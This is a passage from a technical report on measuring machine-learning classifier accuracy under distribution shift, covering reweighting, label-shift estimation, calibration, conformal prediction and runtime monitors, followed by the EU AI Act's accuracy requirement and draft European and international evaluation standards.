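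The satellite and wildlife images come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of benchmarks based on shifts that occur in real applications. Another of its datasets, Camelyon17, is an exception to the pattern. Models must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the final test uses a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent.

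The original test could not distinguish between these models, presumably because they used different features that worked equally well on the familiar hospitals. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced but did not eliminate it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the correlation between the two accuracies was also weak for the wildlife photographs.

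The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can become negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of building or site was partly predictable from the region of the world. They added random label errors to half the training images. Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. The correlation was positive without the label errors, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors.

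Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by relying on irrelevant details, which then change with the conditions. They prove this for linear classifiers, which add up the features of an input, each multiplied by a weight, and answer yes if the total is above zero. Suppose a classifier uses *k* irrelevant features and a shift pushes them against their weights. An input that used to get a yes then gets a no with probability at least 1 − *e*<sup>−Γ</sup>, where

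Γ = *k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²)

Here τ and *M* are the smallest and largest sizes of the weights on these features, γ is the average push against them, σ is the random spread of the push, and *C* is the largest total of any input before the shift. If τ = *M* = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and *C* = 20, the probability is at least 22 per cent for 50 irrelevant features and at least 99 per cent for 100.

At a fixed rate of label errors, a larger dataset contains more errors for a model to memorise, so adding data can raise accuracy on familiar data while lowering it elsewhere. The satellite experiment used an error rate of 50 per cent, far above the average of about 3 per cent that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for common test sets. It shows that the correlation between the two accuracies can reverse, but is weaker evidence that it often does.

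Together, these studies support using test accuracy to choose promising candidates, especially when the differences between them are large, but not to predict a component's miss rate in a new city or hospital. The strongest correlations come mainly from collections of ordinary photographs, and the clearest failure comes from a change of hospital, which is routine for a medical product.

### What to report in place of one figure

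A customer who knows only that the pedestrian component has an accuracy of 98.55 per cent cannot estimate its accuracy in the vans that work late. With the following entries, they could make a reasonable estimate and see where they have no basis for one.

| Entry | Pedestrian component |
|---|---|
| What counts as a positive | a person in the path of a car of stated width |
| Recall by day | 420 of 450, or 93% (interval 91 to 95%) |
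| Recall at night | 30 of 50, or 60% (interval 46 to 72%) |
| Specificity | 9,405 of 9,500, or 99% |
| Recall if half the pedestrians appear at night | 77% (interval 70 to 84%) |
| Precision if 1 image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian | 8% |
| Data source | streets and cameras used, and whether any of them also supplied training data |
| Conditions not tested | for example, wheelchair users at night |

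All rates should come from the threshold the product will use. Counts matter as much as percentages, because customers need the counts to apply their own weights and recalculate the intervals. ISO/IEC also recommend describing any known channel effects in the training data, such as a single type of camera.

The report should include a separate result from at least one site that supplied no training data. *MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for documenting medical image datasets, requires this external validation when the site or scanner is likely to change. It also recommends rechecking whether the model's scores match actual probabilities if people will base decisions on them. An external test gives evidence about the site where it was done, so a product for many sites needs several, and Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own. For the vans, the most useful next step would be to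 collect several hundred more night-time pedestrian images on the streets where the vans will drive.

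## Estimating correctness during operation

Nobody labels the images that the pedestrian component processes on the road, so its developers cannot count its errors there as they did in the test. In some applications, the correct answers become available later. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lending, where a default becomes known only months after the decision. Until then, developers have only the inputs, the outputs and the original test results.

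A component's outputs alone can be a misleading guide to its correctness. The review *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital where new COVID-19 cases changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent while true cases declined, and the hospital had to withdraw the alert algorithm.

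### Why unlabelled data are not enough

In the original test, the pedestrian component raised an alarm on 5.45 per cent of images. Suppose that figure rises to 9.9 per cent in operation. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Images with a pedestrian | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pedestrians | 10% | 1% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| More false alarms | 5% | 5.7% | 94.1% | 45.5% |

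Recall is 90 per cent in both rows. The alarm rate does not show whether precision has improved or nearly halved from the 82.6 per cent measured in the test.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this difficulty affects every method, however closely it analyses the images. Suppose developers know the test distribution perfectly and have unlimited unlabelled images from operation. If two different sets of right answers are compatible with this information, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. A method receives the same data in both cases, so it gives the same estimate and must be wrong in at least one.

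Developers therefore need an assumption that leaves only one possibility. Covariate shift and label shift are each strong enough, but they lead to different estimates from the same data, so developers need to know which one applies.

### Reweighting the test results

Under covariate shift, developers can reweight the test images, as they did for the late-working vans. When they do not know which conditions have changed, they can estimate the weights in three steps:

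1. Mix equal numbers of test images and unlabelled operational images, and train a second classifier to tell them apart.
2. Give each test image the weight *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the second classifier's probability that the image comes from operation. An image with *p* = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.
3. Calculate the weighted share of test images that the component got right.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 292 shifts created by splitting tables of income, credit and health data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's estimates of the model's error were wrong by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, depending on how much the shift affected the model. When the class proportions changed as well, the estimates were wrong by 0.098 to 0.249.

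Their own method changes the weights as little as possible while making chosen averages match those in operation. Test sample *i* gets a weight proportional to

exp(ξ · Φ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>))

where Φ lists the features to match and ξ is the set of coefficients that makes them match. If the only feature is whether an image shows night, the result is the same weighting as for the vans. The method's estimates were wrong by 0.007 to 0.014 under covariate shift and by 0.031 to 0.064 when class proportions also changed. These results are for tables with meaningful columns, and Amoukou and colleagues leave images to future work.

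Reweighting can do worse than ignoring the shift if the data changed for a different reason. Leest and colleagues tested a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one scenario, customers used the service less. In another, a data-processing fault recorded zero activity for a random half of them. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
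|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

After the data fault wrongly recorded some customers as inactive, reweighting gave extra weight to the inactive customers in the test data. Those customers often cancel, but most of the wrongly recorded ones were still using the service. Optimal transport matches each new input to a labelled one and assumes that the right answers have not changed, so it works for the data fault but fails when customers' behaviour changes.

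A dirty lens could cause a similar problem for the pedestrian component. If the dirt darkened daytime images, reweighting would estimate recall from real night images, in which pedestrians might be easier or harder to detect. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults as they occur and reproducing them on labelled data. Developers could add the same dirt to their test images and run the test again.

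### Recovering the class proportions

Under label shift, pedestrians become more or less common but look the same, so recall *r* and the false alarm rate *f* do not change. The alarm rate *a* then reveals the new share of images with a pedestrian:

π = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If a component raises an alarm in 90 per cent of positive cases and 1 per cent of negative cases, an overall alarm rate of 9.9 per cent implies that (9.9 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 10 per cent, of cases are positive. Developers can then recalculate accuracy and precision for that share.

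Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of classes. Let *C* be the confusion matrix from the test, with each count divided by the number of samples, and let *μ* list the share of each output in operation. Then

*w* = *C*<sup>−1</sup>*μ*

where *w* gives the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. The method requires that samples of each class look the same as before, that the test data include every class found in operation, and that *C* has an inverse. With two classes, *C* has an inverse if recall differs from the false alarm rate and both classes appear in the test.

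With *n* labelled test samples, *m* unlabelled operational samples and *k* classes, the squared error in *w* is, with high probability, at most

(*K*/σ²) (‖*w*‖² ln *n*/*n* + *k* ln *m*/*m*)

Here *K* is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of *C*. The value of σ is low when the component confuses classes or when a class is rare. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class, so if that share is 5 per cent, 1/σ² is 400.

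The estimate can fail badly for a rare class, as the pedestrian component shows. Its measured false alarm rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.22 per cent. Suppose the true rate is 0.82 per cent and 1 image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian. The alarm rate will then be about 0.91 per cent, and the formula will give minus 0.1 per cent as the share of images that show a pedestrian.

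In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), Moreo compared counting the positive outputs with a version of this correction that uses probabilities. In one test under label shift, with a simple classifier of white wines, the class share estimated by counting was off by 23 percentage points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 5 points. When the inputs shifted instead, from one collection of reviews to another, counting tended to do better than the correction. The methods that worked best under one kind of shift were generally among the worst under the other.

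Another approach starts with a guess at the class proportions, adjusts each output's probability to fit the guess, averages the adjusted probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cites earlier work in which this did significantly better than the confusion-matrix method when developers first calibrated the probabilities. The approach still assumes that each class looks the same in operation as in the training data. This assumption can fail in medicine, because tumours may look different on another hospital's scanner, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes.

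### Counting confident outputs

Many classifiers give a confidence with each answer, and low confidence often accompanies errors. Garg and colleagues use this in a method called average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled data. For the pedestrian component it is 1.45 per cent, or 145 of 10,000 images.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the same number of images, 145, fall below it. These need not be the images that the component got wrong.
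3. Keep this threshold in operation. If 4 per cent of new images fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 96 per cent.

The method assumes that the share of images below the threshold continues to equal the error rate. The table compares the method with reweighting by confidence and with using average confidence to estimate accuracy. The figures are average errors in percentage points, after calibration on the original data.

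| Shift | Reweighting | Average confidence | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| New version of CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images from other times and places | 4.3 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 11.1 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 27.0 | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 31.5 | 29.9 | 18.3 |

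In the rows with new subgroups, the test images show types of animal or object missing from the training data, such as a particular breed of dog. A model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on these images, so few of its errors fall below the threshold. The same could happen with wheelchair users if the training images contained none.

Moreo's later comparison is less favourable to the confidence threshold. It used the language model BERT on six pairs of review collections. The threshold gave better estimates than assuming no change for three pairs and slightly worse estimates for the other three.

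Even an estimation error of 0.8 percentage points would be large for the pedestrian component, whose error rate is 1.45 per cent. The method estimates accuracy rather than recall, so it may reveal a large decline in accuracy but cannot confirm a low miss rate.

### Calibration

A component is calibrated if the probabilities it outputs match how often it is right. For example, if it gives each of 100 images a 90 per cent probability of showing a pedestrian, about 90 of them should show one.

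To measure calibration, evaluators sort labelled images into bins by probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of images that show a pedestrian. Moreo uses this version of the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>*i*</sub>/*n*) (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)²

Here *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of images in bin *i*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of them that contain a pedestrian, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is their average probability. Many researchers use the absolute difference instead of the square, so published figures may not be comparable.

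A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a serious problem. Suppose a component gives 9,000 images an average pedestrian probability of 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of them show a pedestrian. It gives another 1,000 images an average of 90 per cent, but only 80 per cent of them show one. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, although the component is overconfident on nearly all the images that could trigger the brakes.

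Developers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number chosen on validation data. The correction may not hold on data that differ from the validation data. In Garg and colleagues' satellite experiment, average confidence differed from accuracy by 33.5 percentage points without temperature scaling and by 12.8 points with it. Moreo found that calibration worsened as shifts became larger. Under covariate shift, none of four specialised calibration methods did better than Platt scaling, an ordinary method that assumes no shift.

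Label shift also makes calibrated probabilities inaccurate. A calibrated probability of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. If pedestrians appear in 1 image in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20 but look the same, the odds fall by a factor of about 53, and only about 15 per cent of images with that score show a pedestrian. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) proposes adjusting medical classifiers to an estimate of the new disease prevalence, without new labelled images.

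A change of scanner requires a different correction. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method that assumes prevalence has stayed roughly the same, and advises against using it automatically when too little is known about the cause of the shift.

Moreo proved that calibrating a classifier, estimating class proportions and predicting accuracy are equivalent problems, in that a perfect solution to any one would also solve the other two. Calibration therefore does not remove the need for an assumption.

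### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For the pedestrian component, the set could be "pedestrian", "no pedestrian" or both. The method works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose developers want the set to include "pedestrian" for at least 99 per cent of images that show one. They take 500 labelled pedestrian images not used in training and sort them by the network's score. They then include "pedestrian" in the set for any new image that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the 500.

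This works because, if a new pedestrian image and the original 500 all come from the same conditions, the new image is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The component misses it only if it takes one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5/501, or just under 1 per cent. The general rule for a miss rate of α and *n* images is to use the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down.

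The proof requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the images would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent images from the same conditions meet this requirement, but the guarantee does not apply if the test images were taken by day and the images on the road are taken at night.

Even without a shift, a guarantee based on one threshold for all images holds only on average, and most of those images show no pedestrian. A safety claim therefore needs a separate threshold for pedestrians.

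The guarantee is also an average over all the labelled sets that the developers might have collected. With 999 pedestrian images and the lowest score as the threshold, the average miss rate is 1 in 1,000, but for any particular set there is a 37 per cent chance that the true rate is higher. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 images, the same number that the rule of three gives. A threshold this low may also cause so many false alarms that the component is useless.

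Researchers have adapted the method to changing data. Under covariate shift, developers can reweight the labelled images in the usual way. Under label shift, separate thresholds for each class remain valid because each class still looks the same. Adaptive versions adjust the threshold after each known error, but the correct answers must arrive soon enough to be useful.

All of these still require an assumption or new labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without either, no method can guarantee useful prediction sets with the required coverage for every class. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a small labelled sample from the new conditions to train an "audit" model, which predicts how reliable the original classifier is for each input. This can be easier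 than retraining the classifier. For example, if the new labels contain random errors at a constant rate, the audit model only has to learn that rate.

### Runtime monitors and abstention

A runtime monitor checks a component while the system is operating. Lewis and colleagues include a monitor in their description of any system with a learned component. It raises an alert when a measure such as drift passes a set threshold. Some monitors examine batches of inputs, and others check whether a single output can be trusted.

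Batch monitors make errors too. Amoukou and colleagues measured how often each method detected shifts that made a model worse, and how often it raised an alert for harmless ones. These are the results under covariate shift:

| Method | Harmful shifts detected | Harmless shifts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amoukou and colleagues' weights | 76.5% | 5.6% |
| Classifier that separates old and new data | 75.7% | 17.1% |
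| Kernel mean matching, another reweighting method | 0.9% | 0% |

A company that compared methods only on false alerts would choose kernel mean matching, which missed 99 per cent of the harmful shifts. Even with the best method, only about 22 per cent of alerts would be genuine if 1 shift in 50 were harmful.

Monitoring the alarm rate can also miss a decline in performance. If the pedestrian component's recall fell from 90 to 60 per cent while its false alarm rate rose from 1 to 2.6 per cent, the alarm rate would stay at about 5.45 per cent.

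A component can abstain on a single image when its score is neither high nor low. The table illustrates the drawback of abstaining by applying the rates of the classifier with five published thresholds, described earlier, to 500 images with a pedestrian and 9,500 without.

| Scores on which it abstains | Images answered | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Errors among answers |
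|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (threshold 0.7) | 100% | 375 | 125 | 285 | 4.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 87% | 340 | 20 | 190 | 2.4% |
| 0.01 to 0.9 | 44% | 340 | 0 | 190 | 4.3% |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 40% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Abstaining on 13 per cent of images removes about half of the errors. Abstaining on more than half of the images removes the remaining misses, but the error rate among the answers given rises because the component also withholds thousands of correct answers. In the last row, the error rate rounds to 0 per cent, but the component finds only 90 of the 500 pedestrians. Developers therefore need to report how often a component abstains, separately for images with and without a pedestrian. They must also decide what the car does when the component abstains, such as slowing down until a clearer image arrives.

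A monitor can also reject inputs unlike the training data, as the safety cage in SMIRK does. But the component's output can be correct for an unfamiliar input, such as the construction worker whom the cage rejected, and wrong for a familiar one. How well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor measure of how well it detects wrong outputs.

The monitor's miss rate must therefore be measured on images that the component gets wrong. If a monitor flags 40 of the 50 pedestrians that the component missed in the original test, the share of pedestrians missed without a warning falls from 10 to 2 per cent. But with only 50 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the monitor's detection rate is wide, at 67 to 89 per cent. Improving the component makes this rate harder to measure, because it then makes fewer errors on the same test.

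A single cause can also make both the component and its monitor fail. For example, a dirty lens could affect both if they use the same camera. Morikawa and Matsubara call for an analysis of such failures.

### Labelling a sample from operation

Developers can avoid most of these assumptions by labelling some of the operational data, but this is expensive when the important cases are rare. If pedestrians appear in 1 image in 1,000, annotators would need to examine about 500,000 random images to find 500 with pedestrians. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls label scarcity a fundamental problem and suggests sampling by subgroup to make better use of the labels. For the vans, annotators could label a larger share of night images and weight the results afterwards. They would also need to check some images for which the component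 output "no pedestrian" with high confidence, because those may contain the most dangerous errors.

Later images can provide some labels with little effort. If the component misses a person at 60 metres but detects the same person at 20 metres, developers can go back and count the earlier miss. This method does not identify people whom the component never detected, so the resulting miss rate will be too low.

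When the equipment changes, developers can run the old and new versions side by side. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends processing some slides on both systems and comparing the results. Agreement is evidence that the change has not altered the outputs, but both systems may make the same mistakes, so an expert has to check some of the slides on which they agree.

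## General standards and the European accuracy requirement

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose but sets no minimum figure. Standards committees are writing documents to help companies meet this requirement. These mainly cover how to measure and report accuracy, so companies still have to decide how much accuracy is enough.

### What Article 15 requires

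An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under existing EU product-safety law and needs a third-party assessment before sale. An MRI scanner that uses AI is an example.

The accuracy requirement is in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces online. It has five main parts:

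- The system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life cycle.
- The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup.
- If the system continues to learn after sale, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.
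- The system must resist attacks, such as tampering with the training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Consistent performance is especially hard to demonstrate because a test before sale covers only one point in the life cycle and most operational data are unlabelled.

The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In April 2026 it was still uncertain whether anyone was developing these benchmarks, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical analysis of the requirement (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026).

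"Accuracy" in the Act means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", not the share of test samples it classifies correctly. This definition, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite from the Commission's request for standards, is close to functional correctness. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A level that is appropriate today could therefore be too low in a few years if competing products improve.

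The duty to comply falls mainly on providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market. Their technical documentation must list the metrics, explain why they suit the system, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. Most providers can assess their own compliance, but some systems need an assessment by a notified body, a designated independent organisation. National authorities supervise systems after sale and can impose fines.

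### When the requirement applies

The EU postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under EU product-safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

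The main reasons were that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities they need.

A type of system on sale before the new date can stay on sale without meeting the requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A developer who retrains a model will therefore have to judge whether the new version's design has changed significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

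The Omnibus also changes the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. For example, a learned component that stops lift doors from closing on people would qualify, while one that just sends empty lifts to busy floors would qualify only if its failure could hurt someone.

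Article 15 does not apply directly to high-risk components in aircraft, cars or, since the Omnibus, machinery. The EU is to put corresponding requirements into the laws for each of these industries, so the makers of the pedestrian component would have to follow vehicle law. The Commission can also limit the accuracy requirement for other products if their own safety law protects people at least as well, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

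Late standards can also affect who assesses a product. Some safety laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, they can do this only if they also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. They therefore cannot use this option until a harmonised standard or common specification covers accuracy.

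### Four choices left to providers

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system is accurate enough is never purely technical, because every evaluation includes judgements about which errors and risks are acceptable. They identify four choices that the Act leaves largely to providers: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting a threshold. Their example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma.

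If 2 in 1,000 moles are melanomas, software that always answers "no melanoma" is 99.8 per cent accurate. The same figure has been claimed for a real app, although the headline of the cited news report refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may be a different measure. The choice of metric also determines how much each kind of error counts. A provider can give missed melanomas extra weight, but any fixed weight implies that a patient's death can be traded against the cost of unnecessary appointments, which some ethicists reject.

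A provider who uses several metrics can combine them or report them separately. Combining them gives a single number but hides which errors the software makes. For example, software with 90 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision has the same F1 score, 72 per cent, as software with those figures reversed, but the second misses four times as many melanomas. Reporting the metrics separately avoids this but requires a threshold for each one, so the provider still has to decide which metric matters more.

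The choice of test data can hide poor results for some patients. Developers often use stratified sampling, which gives the training and test sets the same proportions of chosen properties, such as sex or diagnosis. Matching every combination of properties takes a lot of data, so developers may match each property separately. A test set could then have the right share of women and the right share of people with dark skin but contain no dark-skinned women.

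Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, would not reveal this gap. It repeatedly draws new test sets from the original one, so if the original contains no dark-skinned women, none of the new sets will either.

The threshold depends on how people will use the software. If it replaces a dermatologist's check-ups, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only supports family doctors, a lower threshold may be enough. The comparison could be with the average dermatologist or the best one, and a new procedure may have no existing performance to compare with.

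Providers also have to decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. Suppose the required recall is 90 per cent and the software finds 92 of 100 melanomas. The measured recall is high enough, but its 95 per cent confidence interval is 85 to 96 per cent, so the software would fail if the provider required the lower end to exceed 90 per cent. If it found 920 of 1,000, the interval would be 90.2 to 93.5 per cent and it would pass.

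Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not propose a threshold of their own. They want providers to do the following:

- report metrics separately, so that others can see which errors occur
- document the value judgements behind the metrics and how the metrics express them
- disclose how they selected the test data and estimated the uncertainty
- justify the threshold in the light of the other three choices

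They also want auditors and regulators to have enough expertise to examine these choices.

These proposals would make evaluations easier to challenge, but a well-documented threshold can still be too low. The analysis also relies on one main example and does not study how providers behave. It leaves out the medical-device law that would apply to melanoma software and might settle some of the choices.

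### The European drafts

Harmonised standards could make some of these choices more uniform. JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, is writing standards to support the Act.

| Document | Subject | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | accuracy of AI systems in general | in preparation |
| prEN 18281 | evaluation of computer vision | public enquiry began in March 2026; publication planned for March 2027 |
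| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | evaluation of language processing | project approved in November 2023 |
| prEN 18288 | definitions of computer vision tasks | in preparation |
| prEN 18284 | datasets | in preparation |

The general accuracy draft is Part 4 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is to contain terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe an earlier plan for Part 2 to be a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, covering how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. The committee appears to have split the two subjects since then.

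The vision draft, CEN's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*, is much more specific. An evaluator would use it roughly as follows:

1. Identify the system's task, such as object detection, from the definitions in prEN 18288.
2. Choose evaluation methods that suit the task. The draft defines about 40 metrics and explains that no single one works for every task.
3. Prepare test data with the help of prEN 18284.
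4. Calculate the metrics and report the settings that another evaluator would need to reproduce them.

Some of its requirements cover details that can change a result considerably. For example, evaluators must guard against division by zero. If a detector never reports a class of object, its precision for that class is zero divided by zero. Suppose its precision is 80 per cent for each of nine other classes. Its average precision across the ten classes is 72 per cent if the evaluator counts the undefined value as 0, 80 per cent if they leave it out, and 82 per cent if they count it as 1.

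Calibration error is another example. CEN defines it with absolute differences and requires evaluators to state the number of bins. For the overconfident pedestrian component described earlier, squared differences gave a calibration error of 0.001, whereas absolute differences give 0.01.

When a metric is sensitive to unbalanced classes, evaluators must also correct for them, for instance by using balanced accuracy. Evaluators are advised, but not required, to use test data that are statistically representative of operation and suitably balanced. These aims can conflict when an important condition is rare.

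The draft also covers tracking, which means recognising the same object from one image to the next. Association accuracy measures how well a system keeps track of identities. If a tracker finds a pedestrian in all ten images of a sequence but treats her as a new person after the fifth, its detection accuracy is 100 per cent but its association accuracy is 50 per cent. A high detection score alone would have been misleading in the Tempe crash, because the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

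CEN cautions that all these metrics measure performance at one point in time, under defined test conditions, and do not guarantee stable performance at other times or under other conditions. A provider therefore needs other evidence that performance is consistent over the life cycle.

The language draft, ISO/IEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*, has almost the same scope, but for systems that process text or speech. Evaluators are to select, implement and interpret methods suited to these systems, and the draft includes requirements on how to implement metrics and on the technical resources for an evaluation. The two drafts complement each other for a system that handles both images and text, such as one that writes captions.

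Both drafts define evaluation as measuring the quality of a system's results to assess its functional suitability. However, functional suitability also includes completeness, and good results from existing functions do not show that the system has all the functions it needs.

CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* is a planned report on how the harmonised standards fit together. It will contain no requirements, and following it will give no presumption of conformity.

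### International documents on evaluation and testing

The international technical specification TS 25058, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), gives broader advice on evaluating the qualities in ISO/IEC 25059. For functional completeness, it simply refers evaluators to the ratio in ISO/IEC 25023. For functional correctness, it recommends several kinds of test in addition to suitable metrics:

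- Metamorphic testing checks relationships between inputs and outputs. For example, rotating a photograph of a mole should not change the diagnosis.
- An expert panel reviews the results when the system is to replace expert judgement.
- Benchmarking compares the system with an existing method or a similar system.
- Scenario tests use situations chosen by stakeholders or identified in a risk analysis.
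- Simulation suits systems that act physically on their surroundings.
- Field trials can reveal differences between the test environment and real operation.

Software that gave every mole the same diagnosis would pass the rotation test, but an expert panel or a comparison with an existing method would probably reveal the fault.

ISO/IEC also recommend evaluating correctness on production data after release. Their advice to set the decision threshold with business users is less suitable for safety, because errors may harm people who are not users, such as pedestrians hit by a car.

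ISO and IEC leave the details of testing methods to other documents, such as the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, one report in that series calls for developers to justify their metrics based on the model's risks. A separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing AI systems.

ISO and IEC are also turning TS 4213, their technical specification on measuring classification performance, into an International Standard with a wider scope. They registered the draft, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, on 29 May 2026 and then sent it to their members for enquiry.

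Regression predicts a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian. Clustering groups similar items, often without labels, and recommendation selects items that a user may want. Clustering and recommendation need different evaluation methods because there may be no single right answer to compare with the output.

European evaluators will also depend on this draft, because CEN refers to clauses in the unpublished edition of ISO/IEC 4213 for the definitions of accuracy, precision, recall and F1, although its formal list of references still names the 2022 specification. A delay or renumbering in the international document could affect the European one.

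### Should standards include pass marks?

The committees are standardising terms, calculations, evaluation procedures and reports, but generally not the thresholds a system must meet. ISO/IEC leaves thresholds out of TS 25058 because suitable values vary from system to system. CEN intends to describe the typical range of values for a metric, which will help readers interpret a result, but the range will not be a requirement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised accuracy standard to focus on procedure too.

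The main argument for leaving thresholds to providers is that the right level depends on the use. Melanoma software that replaces a specialist needs a different standard from software that decides which patients the specialist sees first. In many fields, scientists also disagree about acceptable error rates. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across the many uses that the Act covers.

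A common accuracy percentage would also mean little without common test data. Small differences in how people select images can change accuracy considerably, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set, so a provider could reach the required percentage by using easier images.

Providers who set their own thresholds have a commercial reason to set them low, and the people harmed by errors may have no say. Regulators may also find it difficult to reject a system without an agreed level. One authority could accept a recall of 85 per cent for melanoma software while another rejected it. The European Union warns in the Omnibus that a lack of standards and guidance could lead to different interpretations across member states.

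There is also a legal argument for more precision. Under the EU's general approach to product law, legislators set the essential requirements and leave technical details to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the requirements should still be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance when no standard exists. It is doubtful whether "appropriate" accuracy meets this condition.

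A general standard can include numerical requirements without imposing the same one on every product. With safety integrity levels, for example, engineers choose the level for each safety function. These levels apply to whole functions rather than to the errors of one component, so they could not be used directly as accuracy thresholds. But they weaken the argument that a general standard cannot set numerical requirements because uses vary.

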